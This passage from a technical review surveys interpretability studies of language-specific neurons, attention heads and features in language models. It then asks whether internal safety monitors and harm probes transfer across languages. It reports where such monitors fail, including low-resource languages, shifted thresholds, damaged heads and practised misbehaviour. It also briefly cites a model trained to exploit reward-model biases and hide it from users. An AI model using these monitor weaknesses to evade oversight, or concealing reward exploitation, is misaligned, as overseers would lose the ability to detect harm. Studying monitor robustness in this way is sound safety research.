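| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Each language got its lowest grade when its own neurons were off, but other languages' grades fell too. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered Spanish grades by 1.50 points and French grades by 1.62. Zeroing the Japanese neurons lowered Japanese grades by 1.02 points and Chinese grades by 1.09. Spanish and Japanese started with lower grades, so they could not fall as far, but many of these neurons clearly serve a group of languages that are related or share characters.

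In one example, with its neurons for Simplified Chinese turned off, the model still described a climber who was excited to reach the top of Everest, but it wrote in Traditional characters, added English sentences, and spelled part of the mountain's name in Latin letters. This suggests that the neurons help control the language of the answer, and that the model can still interpret the question without them.

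Perplexity, the other measure in the study, can't distinguish these two kinds of damage. Suppose a model gives the next French word a probability of 0.5. If it then becomes 99% certain that the text will continue in English, that probability falls to 0.005. Perplexity on such words rises a hundredfold, even if the model is as good as before at choosing among French words. Most studies of language-specific units measure perplexity or the closely related loss, so they may overstate how much a model's knowledge of a language depends on those units.

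### More languages, later layers

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied the same score to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B and three other recent models, and again found that related languages share neurons. In Llama-3.1, Swedish and Danish share 290 language-specific neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Languages with non-Latin scripts have more language-specific neurons (1,492 for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi, 681 for Chinese) and share few of them with Latin-script languages. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that a complex script needs dedicated neurons. Tokenisation could also contribute, since a model may split a rare script into fragments that appear in no other language.

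The two studies found the neurons in different layers. In the largest Llama 2 model, Tang and colleagues counted about 7,000 in the second layer, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and over 1,000 in each of the last four layers. In Llama-3.1, Gurgurov and colleagues found few in the first half of the model and most in layers 17 to 28 of 32. Newer models may need less language-specific processing in their early layers.

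The choice of languages also affects the result. A neuron that is equally active in German, Dutch, Afrikaans, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish and silent in all other languages has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79, in a sample that includes all six. If the sample includes only German from this group, the neuron's entropy is 0, and it looks specific to German. Some of the early neurons in the smaller sample may respond to scripts or word fragments that several languages share. If so, they would stop counting as language-specific as researchers add languages. Running both language sets through the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of languages.

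### Shared neurons in newer models

The entropy score is good at finding neurons that prefer one language, but it is a poor guide to the importance of the rest. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared the two groups directly in 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They use "neuron" for any row or column of any weight matrix. A neuron counts as related to a language if removing it changes the model's output by more than a set amount on every test sentence in that language. They call a neuron shared if it is related to all six languages in the study (English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German), and exclusive if it is related to at least one but not all.

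The term "exclusive" is misleading, because the formula counts a neuron that matters in five of the six languages as exclusive to each of the five. Shared neurons make up about 0.3% of a model, as do the exclusive neurons of each language. The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from one generation of a model family to the next, along with scores on multilingual tests. The correlation between the two averaged 0.92, but some of the groups in that average have only three models.

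To compare the importance of shared and exclusive neurons, they removed each group and divided the rise in perplexity by the number of neurons removed. For example, if removing 300 shared neurons raises perplexity by 6,000 and removing 200 exclusive ones raises it by 4, the effects per neuron are 20 and 0.02, so the shared neurons are 1,000 times as important. In older models such as Llama-7B and the Qwen1.5 series, the two groups mattered about equally. In the Qwen2.5 series, removing the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage than removing the exclusive ones, in all the languages tested. Removing random neurons had little effect.

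Chen, Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign of abstract thought that no longer depends on any particular language. Another possible explanation is that a few down-projection rows produce massive activations. Such a row would meet their definition of a shared neuron, since removing it changes the output for every sentence in every language. Three such rows could cause all the damage, and an average over the whole group would hide this. The results for Llama-7B are evidence against this explanation, because the model collapses without its super weight, yet its shared neurons seemed no more important than the others. Removing either group may have been devastating in that model, or the search may have missed the crucial row. Repeating the removals while sparing the channels with massive activations would help to test the explanation.

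The training experiment by Chen, Zhao and colleagues is harder to explain by massive activations. They trained only the shared or only the exclusive neurons of three Llama models on general text, then tested the models on mathematics problems in five languages other than English. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the exclusive neurons raised the average score by 4.0 points, while training the shared ones raised it by 0.3. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the shared neurons gave the larger gain, 5.7 points compared with 3.6. The researchers infer that the shared neurons of the larger model had little left to learn. But in the smallest model the exclusive neurons again gave the larger gain, 4.2 points compared with 3.1, so the pattern doesn't change steadily with model size.

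### Into a common region and out again

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, propose that many neurons that prefer one language move the residual stream from one region to another. In Llama-3-8B, the vectors for sentences in different languages start out in separate regions, come together in the middle layers, and separate again near the end. Even in the middle layers, Japanese and Korean stay further from English than Dutch and Italian do.

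In each layer, Tezuka and Inoue calculated the centre C of the region a sentence should be heading for, and scored every neuron by how much it alone moves the stream in that direction:

score = average over sentences of [ cos(stream with the neuron's contribution, C) − cos(stream without it, C) ]

A neuron that raises the cosine similarity from 0.60 to 0.62 gets a score of 0.02. In layers 1 to 20, C is the centre of the common region, estimated by averaging English sentences and their translations. In layers 21 to 32, C is the centre of the region for the sentence's own language. The best-scoring neurons are therefore inward transfer neurons in the earlier layers and outward ones in the later layers.

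The inward neurons are mostly not language-specific. The top 1,000 averaged between 0.03 and 0.05 for Dutch, Italian and Korean, and 0.16 for Japanese, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a neuron's value follows whether a sentence is in a given language. The outward neurons averaged between 0.16 and 0.25. This fits with the model moving sentences in all languages to one place, and then to different places for different languages. The scores also suggest that the late neurons with low entropy are largely outward transfer neurons.

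When Tezuka and Inoue zeroed 1,000 inward neurons, about 0.2% of the total, the vectors of a sentence and its translation were hardly more alike than those of two unrelated sentences. They also tested the model on factual questions that it had answered well when intact, scoring its answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the right answer.

| | Dutch | Italian | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
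| Score, intact | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Change with 1,000 inward neurons zeroed | −0.41 | −0.49 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Change with 1,000 random neurons zeroed | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The neurons clearly matter, but the order of the languages is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Dutch and Italian start closest to English, so they should need the transfer least. Perhaps the inward neurons for Dutch and Italian, which overlap heavily (a Jaccard similarity of 0.75), also serve general functions unrelated to transfer. Zeroing them on English questions would test this, because English should need no transfer.

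### Features that follow the language of the context

Because individual neurons can respond to unrelated things, features might show a cleaner division by language. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) therefore studied features in Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, running the same 100 sentences through the models in ten languages. A feature's score for a language is its average activation in that language minus its average over the other nine. One feature in layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B averages 16.51 in Chinese, 4.69 in Japanese, 2.49 in Korean, 1.98 in Thai, and less than 1 in each of the other six. Its average over the nine languages other than Chinese is 1.10, so its score for Chinese is 15.4, even though it is more than a quarter as active in Japanese as in Chinese.

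To remove a feature, Deng and colleagues subtracted from the residual stream everything that points in its direction:

x′ = x − d(d · x)

where x is the stream and d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. They removed the top two features of a language, in one layer at a time. The model's prediction loss rose far more on text in that language than on text in the others. In some layers, removing both French features did more damage to French than the two separate removals added together, which suggests that either feature can partly stand in for the other.

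The separation was incomplete. In six layers of Gemma-2-2B, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and the model got worse at Spanish when Deng and colleagues removed it. Japanese was almost unaffected in every layer. Deng and colleagues left English out of their analysis because it tends to behave differently, so the test does not show whether a model has features it needs only for English.

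The features respond to surrounding text as well as vocabulary. When Deng and colleagues put a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish features became more active on the noun than when it stood alone, and the features for the noun's own language became less active. The effect was stronger in deeper layers. Such features indicate which language the model should continue in, so removing a French one would raise the loss on French text even if the model's knowledge of French stayed intact.

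### Heads that hold the language and heads that hold the meaning

Attention heads are shared in a way that the entropy score would miss. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied translation between English and ten other languages, in both directions. They gave models such as Gemma-3-12B five example translations and a new sentence, without instructions, then spoiled the examples in one of two ways. In the first, the translations were correct but in a mixture of languages, so they didn't indicate which language to write. In the second, they were in the right language but unrelated to the source sentences, so they didn't indicate that the task was translation. They then set one head at a time to its average output under the original examples and measured how far the log-probability of the right next word recovered.

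Fewer than 1% of the heads made a marked difference. The heads that restored the language were mostly different from those that restored the meaning, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.13 between the top 5% of each. Both groups stayed nearly the same across all 20 translation directions. For this task, the model therefore uses a few shared heads to indicate the target language, rather than separate heads for French and Swahili, and their output changes with the language. When Lasnier and colleagues converted the output of the top language head in Gemma-3-4B into vocabulary scores, the highest-scoring words included "French" and "Quebec" for translation into French, and "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili. In this report's terms, such a head has breadth and also carries information about the language.

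The language heads are also necessary, except when the target language is English. After Lasnier and colleagues zeroed 1% of the heads, chosen from the language group, Gemma-3-12B could no longer keep to the target language when translating out of English, and it mixed several languages in one sentence. When translating into English, it still wrote in English. English seems to be the default that the language heads must override. Zeroing the meaning heads made the model translate poorly or repeat the source sentence, and the harm was greatest when the target was English.

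*Focusing on Language* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a different arrangement, in which some heads matter mainly in one language and others matter in all of them. The researchers multiplied each head's output by a factor set to 1, then used the gradient to estimate how much the loss in each language would rise if the factor went to 0. Removing the top 2% of heads for Chinese, except those that all languages need, raised Aya-23-8B's Chinese perplexity from 8.7 to 14.1. The same test on English raised perplexity only from 8.2 to 9.6. With few exceptions, perplexity in each language rose most when its own heads were removed.

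The heads that every language needs made up only about 1% of the total in Aya-23-8B, or about ten heads. Removing them lowered the average quality of the model's summaries in seven languages from 78.5 to 66.2 on a 100-point scale, while removing random heads lowered it only to 77.7. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing about 5% of the heads lowered the average from 66.3 to 49.6. Liu and colleagues report this drop as 19.2 points in their text, but their table gives 16.7. Some of these heads may matter only because they supply a constant.

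The two accounts are compatible because Liu and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, where heads may specialise in the word order or script of one language, whereas Lasnier and colleagues measured how a model works out from examples which language to write. Their lists of heads also depend on the method. In Llama-2-7B, four of the five most important heads from an earlier study of single-word translation were also language heads, but the one ranked first in that study had almost no effect on whole sentences.

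Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, removed the heads in the last 12 layers of a compressed Aya-23-8B one at a time. Some removals changed the score only in English and others only in Hindi. With 384 heads and 500 questions per language, a few such differences would appear by chance, and the study has no test to rule that out.

### Language neurons spare reasoning

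If units divide the work by language, they might also divide it by subject matter. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. It sorted the tasks into four domains, each of which draws on a different network in the human brain. The "language" domain covers tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject, not differences between languages such as French and Thai.

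Every task consists of pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "the key" (is) and "the keys" (are). Han and colleagues estimated a neuron's importance as

(value on the altered input − value on the original input) × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the model's preference between the two answers changes with the neuron's value. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons, replaced their values with those from the other input of the pair, and tested the model on the remaining tasks.

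| Neurons from a task in | Average drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | On tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning (mathematics, logic, code) | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

A model without its language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as well as before. This supports the idea that different neurons handle the form of a text and its content, but it does not show that the content neurons are the same in every human language. Running the reasoning tasks in Thai or Swahili and comparing the selected neurons would test that.

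Han and colleagues used GPT-2 as a baseline because it could not do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed the broad division between language and everything else but no division between the three kinds of reasoning. Findings about single parts of GPT-2 are therefore an uncertain guide to large current models. They are an especially poor guide to how those models choose between languages, because GPT-2 learned almost entirely from English text.

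A model can collapse completely when it loses one super weight or a few activation values, yet no group of neurons in the 46 tasks had a large effect on all the other tasks. The selection method explains this, because it measures importance from the difference in a neuron's activation between two inputs, such as "the key" and "the keys". A massive activation on the first token has the same value for both, so its importance is zero, however badly the model would do without it. Replacing it with its value from the other input would also change nothing.

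Two of the other methods also miss units whose values stay constant. Tang and colleagues' method would never select a neuron that is active on every token in every language, because that neuron has the highest possible entropy. Deng and colleagues' method gives a score of zero to a feature with the same activation in ten languages. Both methods find units whose values vary with the language or the task, but the values a model can't work without hardly vary. So a model can depend completely on a few nearly constant values and still divide the work that varies by language or task among many separate groups of neurons.

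### How widely do models spread the shared work?

Together, these studies suggest that models process much of a text's content with units that many languages share, and that a smaller set of units, mostly neurons in late layers and a few heads, sets the language of the output. Qwen3's late French experts also fit this pattern, since they mainly affected the language of its answers.

The most serious evidence against a widely spread core comes from attention heads. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) began with retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in a text. They hid a sentence in a long document, asked the model a question about it, and counted how often each head's strongest attention fell on the word the model was writing. Of the retrieval heads they found, 57.6% in Qwen2.5-7B, 45.9% in Llama-3.1-8B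 and 41.5% in Phi-3.5 worked in all five languages tested.

Patel and colleagues then asked for the answer in a different language from the document. A head that attends to the English word "park" while the model writes its German equivalent can't be simply copying, and they call it a retrieval-transition head. They used another language model to match words across languages, but only 67% of its matches were right when they checked them against human judgements. They masked 25 heads of each kind and tested the models on mathematics problems in which the question and the answer were in the same language.

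| Accuracy on MGSM | Intact | 25 random heads masked | 25 retrieval heads masked | 25 transition heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 73.2% | 69.2% | 56.0% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, German | 59.2% | 56.0% | 38.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 48.0% | 27.2% | 18.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 33.6% | 32.0% | 31.2% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, German | 27.2% | 30.0% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
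| Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese | 31.6% | 27.2% | 22.8% | 2.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B lost much less performance in English than in German and Chinese, as expected if the heads mainly convert a shared representation into a particular language. Llama-3.1-8B lost nearly all of its performance in English. Answering an English question in English requires no change of language, so those 25 heads, about 2.4% of the total, must do something more basic. For that model at least, the idea that shared work is spread over many units looks wrong, or true only of neurons.

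The size of the drop may exaggerate how much these heads contribute to any single step, because small errors can build up over a long chain of reasoning, as in DeepSeek-R1 without its super experts. On XQuAD, where the model only has to find a short answer in a passage, masking the transition heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average from 31.7 to 24.7. Patel and colleagues also had a language model classify Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers on a set of German exam questions. Incoherent or repetitive text made up 64% of the failures with the transition heads masked, compared with 13% with the retrieval heads masked.

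Language-specific units mainly set the output language, but this pattern has exceptions too. Without its early experts for Swahili, Qwen3 misread Swahili questions, so some language-specific units are needed for understanding, at least in languages that a model knows less well. The early neurons that Tang and colleagues found in Llama 2 may also help with understanding. Researchers could separate the two roles by removing a language's neurons or heads and grading each answer on its meaning, regardless of the language it is in.

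## Can a monitor that reads one unit cover every language?

Developers do most of their safety training in English, and models refuse harmful requests less reliably in many other languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages that are common on the web, but only 43.9% in six that are rare there, such as Swahili and Khmer. A monitor could catch some of the harmful requests that models fail to refuse.

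If text in every language passes through one shared unit, a single detector on that unit might be enough to monitor them all. Developers have many labelled examples of harmful requests in English but few in Khmer, so they could train the detector in English and use it in Khmer. Reading one number per token would take almost no compute. For this to work, besides being active in every language, the unit must change its value when the text is harmful, and in much the same way in each language.

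### Why a constant makes a poor monitor

The units that a model can't do without often hardly change at all, and information theory limits what a monitor can learn from them. If U is the unit's value and X records whether a text is harmful, the information that one gives about the other is

I(U; X) = H(U) − H(U | X) ≤ H(U)

H(U), the entropy of U, measures in bits how uncertain U's value is in advance. H(U | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. The information therefore cannot exceed H(U).

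When harmful and harmless texts are equally common, telling them apart perfectly takes one bit. A unit that has the same value on 99 texts out of 100 and a different value on the other has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Even if the different value appeared only on harmful texts, a monitor reading this unit would be right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The massive activation on a BOS token is the same for every text, so its entropy is zero.

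Such a unit could still help check that a model is intact. The largest activation in Llama-2-13B varies by only about 1% between texts, so a reading far from its usual value would point to a corrupted weight or a bad compression step. The check would cover only the part of the model that produces the value. Fine-tuning left super weights where they were, so someone could probably train a model to stop refusing without changing the reading much. A checksum of the weight file would detect any change to the weights, so the unit would be useful mainly for errors that arise while the model runs.

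### A harm direction that languages share

A direction in the residual stream is a better candidate than a single unit. Researchers usually find one by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts. The monitor then projects a new prompt's activation onto this direction to get a single score. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues that these directions are nearly parallel across languages, at least in languages where the model reliably refuses.

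Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model built for English and the major Indian languages. They used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. A probe identified a text's language correctly 99.6% of the time in layer 1, 40% in layer 11 and 96% in layer 18 (chance is 17%). In layer 11, where the probe was least accurate, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of 0.90.

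An angle of this size may not matter much. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a probe for harmful requests worked about equally well on later versions of the model it was trained on, although the direction had turned by up to 35 degrees (a cosine of 0.82).

The strength of the signal may matter more. In Sarvam-30B, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. Multiplying the latter by the cosine of 0.90 gives a gap of 20 to 23 along the English direction, a little over half the English gap. How much this hurts detection also depends on how widely the scores vary. Kompella and Mahajan found that probes for harm were about seven percentage points more accurate in English.

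The harm direction is a weak guide to whether the model will refuse. Kompella and Mahajan also computed a refusal direction, the difference between the residual stream when the model refuses and when it complies. This was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with an average cosine of at most 0.10. The method may account for part of the angle, since one direction was computed from the user's request and the other from the point where the model gives its verdict. But refused and answered requests also differed only weakly along the harm direction, by less than one standard deviation at best. A monitor that reads the harm direction could therefore flag a harmful request without showing whether the model was about to help with it.

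Monitoring experts would be even less reliable. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts per layer whose use was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of the ten with each Indian language in layer 11, but no more than two in the last layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap also peaked in the middle layers, and it disappeared by the last layer. A monitor that tracked experts in late layers would need a separate list for each language.

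### One threshold for every language

A detector also needs a threshold, and a threshold chosen in English can fail even when the direction works. Suppose that scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless English prompts and on 3.61 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and catches 90% of the harmful prompts. If harmful prompts in another language score one standard deviation lower, the same threshold catches

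Φ(2.61 − 2.33) = Φ(0.28) ≈ 61%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Whether a new threshold can repair this depends on what happens to the harmless prompts.

| Illustrative case | Threshold | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.33 | 90% | 1% | 0.995 |
| All scores one lower | 2.33 | 61% | 0.04% | 0.995 |
| All scores one lower, new threshold | 1.33 | 90% | 1% | 0.995 |
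| Only harmful scores one lower | 2.33 | 61% | 1% | 0.967 |
| Only harmful scores one lower, new threshold | 1.33 | 90% | 9% | 0.967 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, a monitor can have an excellent AUC in every language and still miss 39% of harmful prompts in some of them.

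Aziz and colleagues built a harm direction from the ten common languages, and its AUC was above 0.85 for most of the 23 languages. But harmful prompts in the rare languages scored lower, and thresholds chosen in the common languages often worked poorly for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Adding one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language often improved the results, which suggests that much of the problem was a shift in scores that recalibration can fix.

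A monitor can also need recalibration when the dataset changes, not just the language. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold chosen on one dataset failed on another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

The AUCs that Aziz and colleagues report may be too flattering, because their harmless prompts come from a general set of instructions. A probe could separate those from harmful requests by style or length. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages, first with easy harmless prompts and then with XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. (They describe both halves of XSTest as safe requests. That is probably a slip, since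 their numbers match its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts.)

The table shows most of their results. The fourth column, which isn't theirs, gives the detection rate at 1% false alarms. It is calculated from each AUC with the formula Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 2.33), which assumes normal distributions with equal spread.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy AUC | Qwen2.5-7B, hard AUC | Implied detection, hard prompts | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard AUC |
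|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 94% | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 87% | 0.995 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 59% | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 57% | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 41% | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 12% | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 11% | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 2% | 0.547 |

The probe seems to work in every language on easy prompts, but on hard ones it is close to chance in Amharic and would be nearly useless in Telugu and Swahili at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Even Mandarin's small drop in AUC could mean a third fewer detections if the normal approximation is roughly right, although Balani and Panda say that high-resource languages lose almost nothing.

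Machine translation errors could explain some of the drop. XSTest includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, and a translation may use a verb that applies only to living things. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how many characters matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same scores, but AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This is good evidence that poor translation in general doesn't explain the drop, though this measure could miss one badly chosen verb.

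The choice of layer may also have hurt transfer. Balani and Panda picked the layer where each probe worked best in English, which among Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers was layer 13 for the easy prompts and layer 23 for the hard ones. Tezuka and Inoue found that languages separate again near the end of a model, so an earlier layer might work worse for English but better for Swahili. Choosing the layer with the best average performance across several languages would test this.

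### Languages that a model barely handles

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less transfer. They worked with Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi and had native speakers correct the translations. For each language L, they took the difference r between the harmful and harmless averages and calculated how much of the English signal it retained:

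retained share = (r_English · r_L) / (r_English · r_English)

Midway through three models, the share was below 10% in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. In six cases the share was negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. By the same formula, the share was between 53% and 60% for the Indian languages in Sarvam-30B, perhaps because its developers built it for those languages.

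These results conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5 and Llama but found performance well above chance in every language. Oppong and colleagues derived their direction from English alone, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, which should remove some English-specific features. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction most reduced refusals, while Oppong and colleagues report layer 16 for every model. The two studies also used different prompts. Applying both directions to both sets of prompts would show which difference matters.

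Harmful and harmless prompts also separated less cleanly in low-resource languages on a measure that doesn't depend on any one direction. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, calculated silhouette scores for the two groups of prompts in Qwen2.5-14B. The score compares each prompt's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group, and its maximum is 1. It was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English but about 90% in Tajik and Bashkir. A low silhouette score doesn't rule out a good probe, since groups that overlap in most directions can still separate in one. But a monitor would be most useful in these languages, and an English direction probably wouldn't work well in them.

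### Shared features in a model built for many languages

The trouble may be that most models learn mainly from English. The research group Cohere Labs designed Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion weights, for more than 70 languages. In *Inside Tiny Aya*, a project in the group's open-science programme, Shaikh, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on layer 28 of 36 and tested it on about 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 61 languages. About 76% of the features were active across many languages and scripts, 6% mainly in one script and 1.4% mainly in one language.

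A monitor would therefore have plenty of shared features to choose from, but they are not equally active in every language. An average token activated about 645 features in Irish, 218 in Yoruba, 143 in English and 90 in Gujarati. Differences in how the model splits text into tokens don't seem to explain this range. A monitor that summed activity across many features would probably need a separate baseline for each language. The analysis also provides little evidence about several African languages, because six were missing from the autoencoder's training data.

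Shaikh and colleagues also tested whether features associated with Thai indicate the quality of an answer in Thai. The model had answered a question about the former royal capital Ayutthaya by describing an invented Indian actress in perfect Thai. Over 30 answers, the correlation between the activity of the Thai features and a quality score was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.41, which rules out only a strong relationship. Overall activity was concentrated in fewer features when an answer became repetitive (a correlation of −0.41 between the spread of activity and repetition), so a readout of many features could catch a failure that the Thai features miss.

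### Reading many concepts at once

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, goes much further in this direction. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. To build it, the researchers measured how a small change in one layer affects the final residual stream at the same token and all later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. For a residual stream vector h,

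lens(h) = softmax( W · norm(J · h) )

where W is the matrix that turns the final stream into vocabulary scores. The result is a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later. About 25 of these directions are typically active at a time, and together they explain at most 10% of the variation in the residual stream.

The list of top words can reveal things that a detector for harmful requests would miss. One model had been trained to exploit biases in the reward models that score answers during training, and to hide this from users. Even on neutral questions such as simple sums, its top 25 words included "reward" and "bias", which never appeared in a comparison model's list. The researchers knew which words to look for, but people monitoring a model in practice might not.

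There is some evidence that the readout works across languages. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing the direction for "big" with the one for "long" changed the model's answer to the Chinese word for "long". When another Claude model read fabricated search results, though, the readout contained the Chinese character for "fake" as well as the English word, so a monitor should look for both. A comparison across translated prompts is needed to find out whether "fraud" appears as reliably when a model deceives someone in Swahili.

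Some processing bypasses these directions. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens directions, the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage but still continued it in fluent Spanish. They warn that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might also not appear in the readout.

### Several monitors instead of one

If a monitor reads only one direction, a shift in the value along that direction can make it miss every harmful request at once. An unfamiliar language, later training or a deliberate attack could cause such a shift.

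Using several monitors helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three monitors each catch 61% of harmful prompts in some language with 1% false alarms, and their errors are independent. Flagging every prompt that at least one monitor flags would catch 1 − 0.39³, or 94%, of the harmful prompts, with about 3% false alarms. A single monitor with its threshold lowered to give 3% false alarms would catch only about 77% in the same normal model. But if all three monitors read the same direction in neighbouring layers, they would miss mostly the same prompts, and their combined catch rate would stay near 61%.

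Adding directions is not enough. Aziz and colleagues compared their single direction with a classifier that used ten, all taken from the same layer and the same prompts. On two other safety benchmarks, the single direction did best for Qwen and Gemma after they reset its threshold with one example.

Even the Jacobian lens depends on a small, shared group of attention heads. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies these heads, which make up 1% of those in the relevant layers and carry between tokens the kind of content that the lens reads. Switching them off removed a third of the lens's top 25 words in the most affected layers, compared with 14% for random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions. Damage to a few heads could therefore weaken the monitor while the model seemed to work almost normally.

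A more independent set of monitors might combine a harm score from the middle layers, a later reading of whether the model is refusing, and a separate classifier that reads a translation of the answer. The work on Sarvam-30B supports pairing the two internal readings, since they lie nearly at right angles. Together, they should raise an alarm when a request is harmful and the model isn't refusing it. The near-right angle doesn't guarantee independent errors, so developers would have to count how often the monitors miss the same prompts in each language. A language that the model barely handles could cause both internal readings to fail at once.

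## Can changing one unit steer a model in every language?

A unit that is useless for monitoring could still be useful for steering, which means changing activations while the model runs. Monitoring requires a unit whose value differs between harmful and harmless text, but an experimenter can steer by shifting the residual stream in any direction that later layers respond to.

Steering a model "in every language" can mean two things. Language control makes the model write in a chosen language. Behavioural control uses one intervention to change something else, such as the tone of an answer, whatever language the user writes in. Most experiments so far concern language control.

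### How far one neuron can turn the stream

The column of the down-projection that holds a neuron's weights, v, is the neuron's write direction. To steer with a single neuron, an experimenter adds a multiple of v to the stream r:

new stream = r + a · v

The next block normalises its copy of the stream, so only the stream's direction matters. The strength of the push therefore depends on the angle between the new stream and v.

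Let t be the length of the addition divided by the length of the original stream. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so r and the addition form the two short sides of a right triangle. If r has length 1, the addition has length t and the new stream has length √(1 + t²). The cosine of the angle between the new stream and v is then

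cos = t / √(1 + t²)

| Length of the addition relative to the stream (t) | Cosine with the write direction | Cosine with the original stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.55 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The curve saturates as the addition grows. Tripling the addition from 1 to 3 raises the cosine with v only from 0.71 to 0.95, while the similarity to the original stream falls by more than half. A very large addition therefore gives later layers nearly the same input whatever the text is, as a massive activation does.

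### A window between too little and too much

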